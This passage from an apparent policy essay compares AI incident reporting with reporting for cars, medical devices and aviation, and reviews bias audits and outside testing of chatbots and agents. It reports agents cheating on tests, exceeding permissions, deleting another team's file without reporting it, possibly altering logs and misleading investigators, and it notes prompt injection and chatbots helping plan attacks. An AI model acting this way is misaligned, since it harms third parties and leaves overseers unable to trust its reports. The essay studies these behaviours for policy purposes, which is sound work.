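The reports still depend on companies' honesty. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. The company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Investigators could check Cruise's account because the crash happened on a public street and Cruise had video of it. They would find it harder to check a company's account of an event inside its own servers.

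Late and incomplete reports also reduce the value of the data. In 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because some of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla has also withheld its written crash descriptions from the public data as confidential business information, so readers often cannot tell what the car did.

### Medical-device reports

Makers of medical devices have had a broader duty for decades. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about some near misses, namely malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report. Hospitals, where the devices are used, must report too, so the system does not depend entirely on what manufacturers find out.

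The FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year, or about 8,000 per working day. If an analyst could read 40 a day, the agency would need 200 people to read each report once. In practice, it sorts and searches the reports, and one about an unusual fault can easily be left waiting to be read.

Many reports are also late, or have no valid dates to show whether they are. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) examined roughly 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days and nearly 14% arrived later. Most of the others had missing or invalid dates, and a deadline is hard to enforce if a company can leave out the date it runs from.

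The FDA tried to reduce the reporting burden by letting some manufacturers send summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports, but these summaries did not appear in its public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this separate system since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public records before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data.

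Summary reporting was a reasonable way to handle the volume of reports. Keeping the summaries from the public caused the problem. An AI regulator could avoid this by publishing the number of incidents for each type of system, even if it kept the details private.

### Confidential aviation reports

In December 1974, a TWA crew descended too early and crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

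The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, was partly a response to that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this does not cover accidents or crimes. People have submitted more than two million reports.

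Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports is as hard to interpret as the number of complaints about AI. The reports are valuable mainly because someone who was in the cockpit explains what went wrong, including things no instrument recorded.

Information about near misses prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters there from October 2021 to December 2024, including 85 very close ones. The authorities had this data before the crash but had not changed the helicopter route.

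These precedents only partly support copying aviation's approach. A pilot who reports a mistake gives up some privacy in return for protection from a penalty, and the pilot's life depends on safer flying. An AI company has no comparable personal stake, and its reports might reveal weaknesses to competitors or provide evidence to people suing it. This arrangement may suit engineers who notice problems inside AI companies better than the companies themselves.

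### Broad and narrow triggers

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, and list uses for the information besides preventing a repeat, such as discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. If a broader reporting trigger had covered the 2026 incidents, officials could have started looking for a common pattern without waiting for companies or journalists to reveal each case.

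*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that incident reporting should be a legal duty because, as with nuclear power and aviation, a single failure of frontier AI can threaten national security. If the worst outcome is severe enough, a regulator cannot wait for several examples of it, so near misses are the only evidence available in quantity.

One argument for narrow reporting triggers is that every report takes time to investigate and write, and the same engineers may be needed to fix the fault. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves companies room to experiment because its rules address demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. California's emergency office similarly told Mission Local that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

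A broad duty could also produce more reports than the regulator can read. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, that 0.1% of them involve a blocked attempt to exceed the agent's permissions, and that each attempt counts as a near miss. The company would have to file 1,000 reports a day, most of them describing safeguards that worked. If one official can read 20 reports a day, the regulator would need 50 officials for that company alone.

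Penalties make this worse by encouraging defensive reporting. In California, a company that fails to report a qualifying incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while one that files an unnecessary report loses only the time spent writing it. If its lawyers think there is a 5% chance that an event qualifies, and expect the state to find out, the expected penalty for not reporting is up to $50,000, so they will advise filing. They may also advise saying as little as possible, which would leave the regulator with many reports that contain little information.

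The risk of flooding regulators with reports is a good reason not to treat all events alike, but it does not justify California's threshold. Regulators can require quick, detailed reports of serious incidents and a monthly count of minor ones. The company in the example would then submit 12 counts a year instead of 365,000 separate reports, and officials could ask for details if the count jumped. An agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems belongs in the first group even if it does no lasting damage, because it is rare and serious. Such events would fall under OpenAI's own proposed definition, which is conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

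Narrow triggers also undermine the purpose of SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and say that California must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Legislators who want to regulate only demonstrated risks need a way to find out about them.

#### Which companies a trigger reaches

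J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab raise a different objection in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an agent built on it. They would look instead at how independently the agent acts, what tools it can use and where it is deployed. An agent based on a small model may have access to a hospital's records, while one based on a frontier model may only summarise articles.

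Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system, because developers cannot observe incidents when other people run their openly available models. Hospitals' duty to report device failures is a precedent, but such a duty would be harder to apply to AI. A hospital knows which pump it bought, while a small firm may not know which model its booking software uses.

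### Confidentiality and independent investigation

McGregor blames companies' silence on fear of lawsuits. That fear also affects the design of reporting laws, because a candid report could help a victim's lawyer as well as engineers at other companies. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. After considering trade secrets and security, officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list the company's competitors as recipients (Counsel Stack).

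This secrecy may encourage fuller reports, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. If California's yearly summary lists only a total of three reported incidents, a researcher who knows of a fourth cannot tell whether the developer failed to report it or officials counted it under another name. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that actionable information should reach "the right sets of actors" in time. For a security flaw that attackers could still exploit, those may be only the companies that can fix it, but the case for secrecy is much weaker once they have fixed it.

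GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests an upfront payment that developers would recover gradually by taking part in good faith. Protection from all liability would leave people harmed by an incident without legal claims. A narrower rule could let them sue on other evidence but stop them from using the report itself. American law already bars NTSB accident reports from civil suits for damages, but families of crash victims can still sue airlines.

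Protection makes more sense if someone independent checks the company's account. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation of a reported incident. However, the AI Office gained stronger powers in July to request information, run evaluations and impose fines. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

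METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the Hugging Face breach with access that OpenAI granted voluntarily, which limited what they could learn. OpenAI restricted the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May, Mission Local reports. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could explain much of what the agents did, but they could not determine what OpenAI knew beforehand.

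In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend an independent agency, modeled on transport safety boards, to investigate significant AI incidents. GovAI would reserve such investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify in advance what data developers must preserve. That requirement matters more for AI than for aircraft because logs may be routinely deleted and the AI agents may have altered them. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

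### Reports from the public

Both American laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents. New York's form will collect the same four pieces of information as California's, according to the statutory text reproduced by IRMI, an insurance publisher. In California, the emergency office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so it could lawfully leave every public report unread.

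Dixon and Frase, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favour a hybrid of three channels. Companies would have to report certain events, individuals and organisations could voluntarily report others under clear guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report through a simple channel of their own. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. Mandatory reporting by companies can standardise the format and reduce the gaps, but it covers only specified events. Public reports can reveal harms that legislators did not anticipate.

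The public includes people and organisations with far better evidence than a typical chatbot user. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files for more than two months. A channel for affected organisations would have let them report what they saw without proving that it met a legal definition, or even that AI was responsible. The regulator could then ask developers whether their agents had been involved.

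Two separate channels also make it possible to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Companies have reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If they are equally likely to report the others, their 40 reports also represent 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100 incidents

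The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 would be missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, which they probably would not be. A company is more likely to report an incident that it expects an outsider to reveal, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The method also cannot count incidents that neither a company nor an outsider had any chance of noticing, such as a chatbot suggesting slightly lower salaries to women when nobody has tested it for this. Even so, if a regulator found that 18 of the 30 outside reports were missing from the companies' filings, it could ask the companies about those 18 cases.

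## Audits and outside testing

An auditor can find unfair treatment that no individual could see, by comparing many cases at once. Suppose that screening software assesses 100 men and 100 women for a job, and advances 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The auditor divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

30% / 50% = 0.6

A woman whom the software rejected sees only her own result, not the percentages of men and women who advanced. If the software treated both sexes alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about four of every 1,000 such samples. If five of ten men and three of ten women had advanced, the ratio would be the same but would be very weak evidence of unequal treatment.

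American regulators and employers often apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that compares this ratio with 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant experience.

### New York's bias audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the bias audits and notices that New York City's hiring law requires. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

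The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Each employer judges whether its own tool influences decisions enough to be covered, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. An employer with no posted audit might also be waiting for an auditor or keeping its audit private. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, a situation the paper calls null compliance. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

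The audits that employers posted looked remarkably good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Employers had a reason to withhold worse results, which a federal investigator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use against them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Interviews cannot establish how often this happened, but selective publication is a more plausible explanation for the results than almost every tool being fair.

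The State Comptroller's later review of 32 companies found that posted audits can have faults too. Even if the city required employers to file their audits every year, a missing audit would be informative only if employers with no tool to audit also had to file a statement.

A good ratio can also hide unfair treatment. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from an American research institute, objected that the city's draft rules limited audits to sex and race or ethnicity. Suppose hiring software advances 50% of men, 25% of mothers with a gap in their CV, and 50% of other women. If those mothers make up a fifth of female applicants, 45% of women advance overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%). The ratio for women is then 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold, even though those mothers are half as likely to advance as other applicants.

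Employers may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the audits in *Null Compliance* omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason. This avoids misleading results from tiny samples, but the smallest groups, often indigenous people, can't learn from the audits how the software treats them.

Auditors often have too little access to explain the ratios they calculate. Most employers lease their software, and typically neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's model or training data. An auditor with the applicants' results could find a ratio of 0.6 and still not know which feature of the software caused it.

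### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which use AI to recommend and moderate content. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that auditors must assess compliance with all of a service's duties at least once a year and give a clear opinion. The audited company must verify that its auditor is capable and independent.

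Nearly all of the first Digital Services Act audit reports, which covered 19 services in 2024, contained negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round, which covered 21 platforms and two search engines. According to a KPMG summary, content moderation received the most negative opinions, and many platforms still had trouble with the channels through which people report illegal content. Auditing these channels is useful because a user whose report goes unanswered cannot tell whether the platform ignores other users' reports too.

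Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, was more critical of the first round. The Big Four accounting firms produced most of the reports, which he found unambitious, with gaps he considers illegitimate. The auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in depth, especially those from recommendation algorithms. Accountants are experienced at checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but to find out whether an algorithm steers teenagers towards posts about self-harm, they would need to run experiments on it. KPMG is one of the Big Four, so its comparison is a better guide to what auditors concluded than to how well they worked.

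Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) treats the change as a substitute for carrying out FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but any auditor can see that it might lose a client by writing a critical report.

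Having someone else assign and pay the auditors would remove much of this pressure. In a 2013 study cited in *Null Compliance*, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this idea on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about systemic risk.

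### Researchers posing as teenagers

Outside testers can work without a company's payment or permission by opening ordinary accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger protections and alerts to parents when a child might be in danger. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, had already been testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. It repeated many of the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

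Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the results as a member of the team:

| Test | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline, where clinicians thought it warranted | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

ChatGPT also refused sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers more often than before to talk to an adult they trusted. The weight to give the fall in hotline referrals depends on the number of relevant prompts. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine with 100 relevant prompts in each round, but less than once in 1,000 with 500.

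The parental alerts did worst. Testers posing as 13-year-olds used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted up to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert. In a separate test, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from adult accounts, mentioning middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. OpenAI, which says its software can estimate a user's age, never moved these accounts to the teen version.

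Families would struggle to discover either fault. A parent who receives no alert assumes nothing is wrong, and a child who is hiding an eating disorder is unlikely to complain that ChatGPT did not alert their parents.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. After the tests, OpenAI also disclosed that the alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler says failures continued well beyond that period. The team received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The tests are therefore good evidence that the system can miss a child's first disclosure, but they cannot establish what share of all crises it misses. Testers could not see whether ChatGPT had flagged a conversation internally and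 then decided against an alert.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate got similar results in November. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), it found that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. It also found that OpenAI almost never notified parents. Testers chose the prompts because they were risky, so these percentages don't measure how often children get harmful responses in their usual conversations. A test that counts only missed alerts also can't detect unnecessary ones, so a chatbot that alerted parents after every conversation would pass it.

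Testers who pose as users can also compare companies. The Center and CNN created accounts for imaginary 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots and asked for help planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten were willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the would-be attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

Audit findings can go out of date as soon as a company changes its model. The EU's Better Internet for Kids (2026) reports that when the Center put the same questions to ChatGPT before and after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%. GPT-5 also followed 99% of its responses with a prompt to continue the conversation. A year later, Common Sense Media found that the teen version had largely dropped such follow-up questions, though it still used other language that invited teenagers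 to stay. The 43%, 53% and 41% do not establish a trend, because only the first two are known to come from the same questions.

### Giving every model the same tasks

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs standard tests on new models soon after their release and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or by reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeated each version of a scenario five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the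 deletion.

In one test, an AI agent asked to free up space deleted another team's file. Researchers could see both the freed space and the deletion. Outside a test, the person who assigned the task would see only that the agent had freed the space, and the other team would notice the missing file but might never learn that an AI agent had deleted it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
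|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the ranking are unreliable. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance, though chance cannot explain the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An average can also hide where an agent cheats. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. A company whose work resembled the scenario where the first model always cheated would be much safer with the second. Gray Swan publishes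 results for each environment, so buyers can check for this.

A model with a low score for cheating may still be unsafe in other ways. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on those tests.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes about a model. A developer that disliked its public score could buy its private evaluations from another company, much as X changed auditors. Anyone can reuse the published data, which makes errors easier to find. But Gray Swan withholds the test items to keep them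 out of training data, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a scenario is realistic or fair.

Testers can miss cheating as well. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute had a language model read records of other models' reasoning and actions and mark any cheating. The institute checked this monitor against examples people had identified, but still advises treating the resulting rates as minimums.

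None of these figures measures how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Suppose one real task in 100 offers an opportunity like those in Gray Swan's scenarios. An agent that cheats on 8% of those opportunities would cheat on 0.08% of all tasks, which is still 800 times a day if companies give it a million tasks a day. To make this calculation for real agents, we need to know how often such opportunities arise, and the people who give agents their tasks are well placed to help find out.

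### Why auditors of personalised systems need users

A test account is also a poor substitute for a real one when a system adapts to its user. All four parental alerts in the ChatGPT tests came from accounts with weeks of history, so a tester who had used only new accounts would have concluded that the alerts never worked. A chatbot with memory may answer the same question differently for someone who has confided in it for months. An auditor who described the business idea from a new account might well get sensible criticism that the man himself never received.

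Testers can simulate a user's history with an AI system by having software hold long conversations with it, which is worth doing because they can vary one detail at a time. But they have to guess what people talk about over several months, and the most dangerous histories may be ones no tester would think to invent.

An auditor could instead ask a sample of real users to share their conversations and answer questions about what happened afterwards, without relying on them to detect the fault. The man would not need to recognise the flattery, because the auditor could compare his conversations with those of 1,000 other people who had asked about a new business. He could also tell the auditor that he had invested his savings, which might not appear in the company's logs. Mozilla's browser extension for YouTube viewers partly took this approach, although it still relied on viewers to decide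 which videos they regretted.

Users who volunteer to share their conversations with auditors would differ from other users, so auditors could invite people at random and record who declined, which would show how unrepresentative the sample might be. The conversations would also contain details about relatives and colleagues who had not agreed to share anything, so auditors would need to remove those details or examine the conversations without copying them.

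Published user reports can help auditors decide what to test. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports of AI agents misbehaving from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and uses a language model to sort them. It labels 1,566 (43%) as overeagerness, 622 (17%) as destructive actions and 217 (6%) as reward hacking, the usual term for the kind of cheating Gray Swan measures. A report can have several labels.

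The seven-to-one ratio of reports may overstate how much more common overeager agents are than cheating ones. A programmer soon notices that an agent has rewritten files she did not ask it to touch, but a successful cheat looks like finished work. Testers could turn the real situations described in overeagerness reports into scenarios and run them on every model to measure how often each one oversteps. To measure cheating, they would have to rely less on reports and inspect a random sample of finished tasks, including those that satisfied the user.
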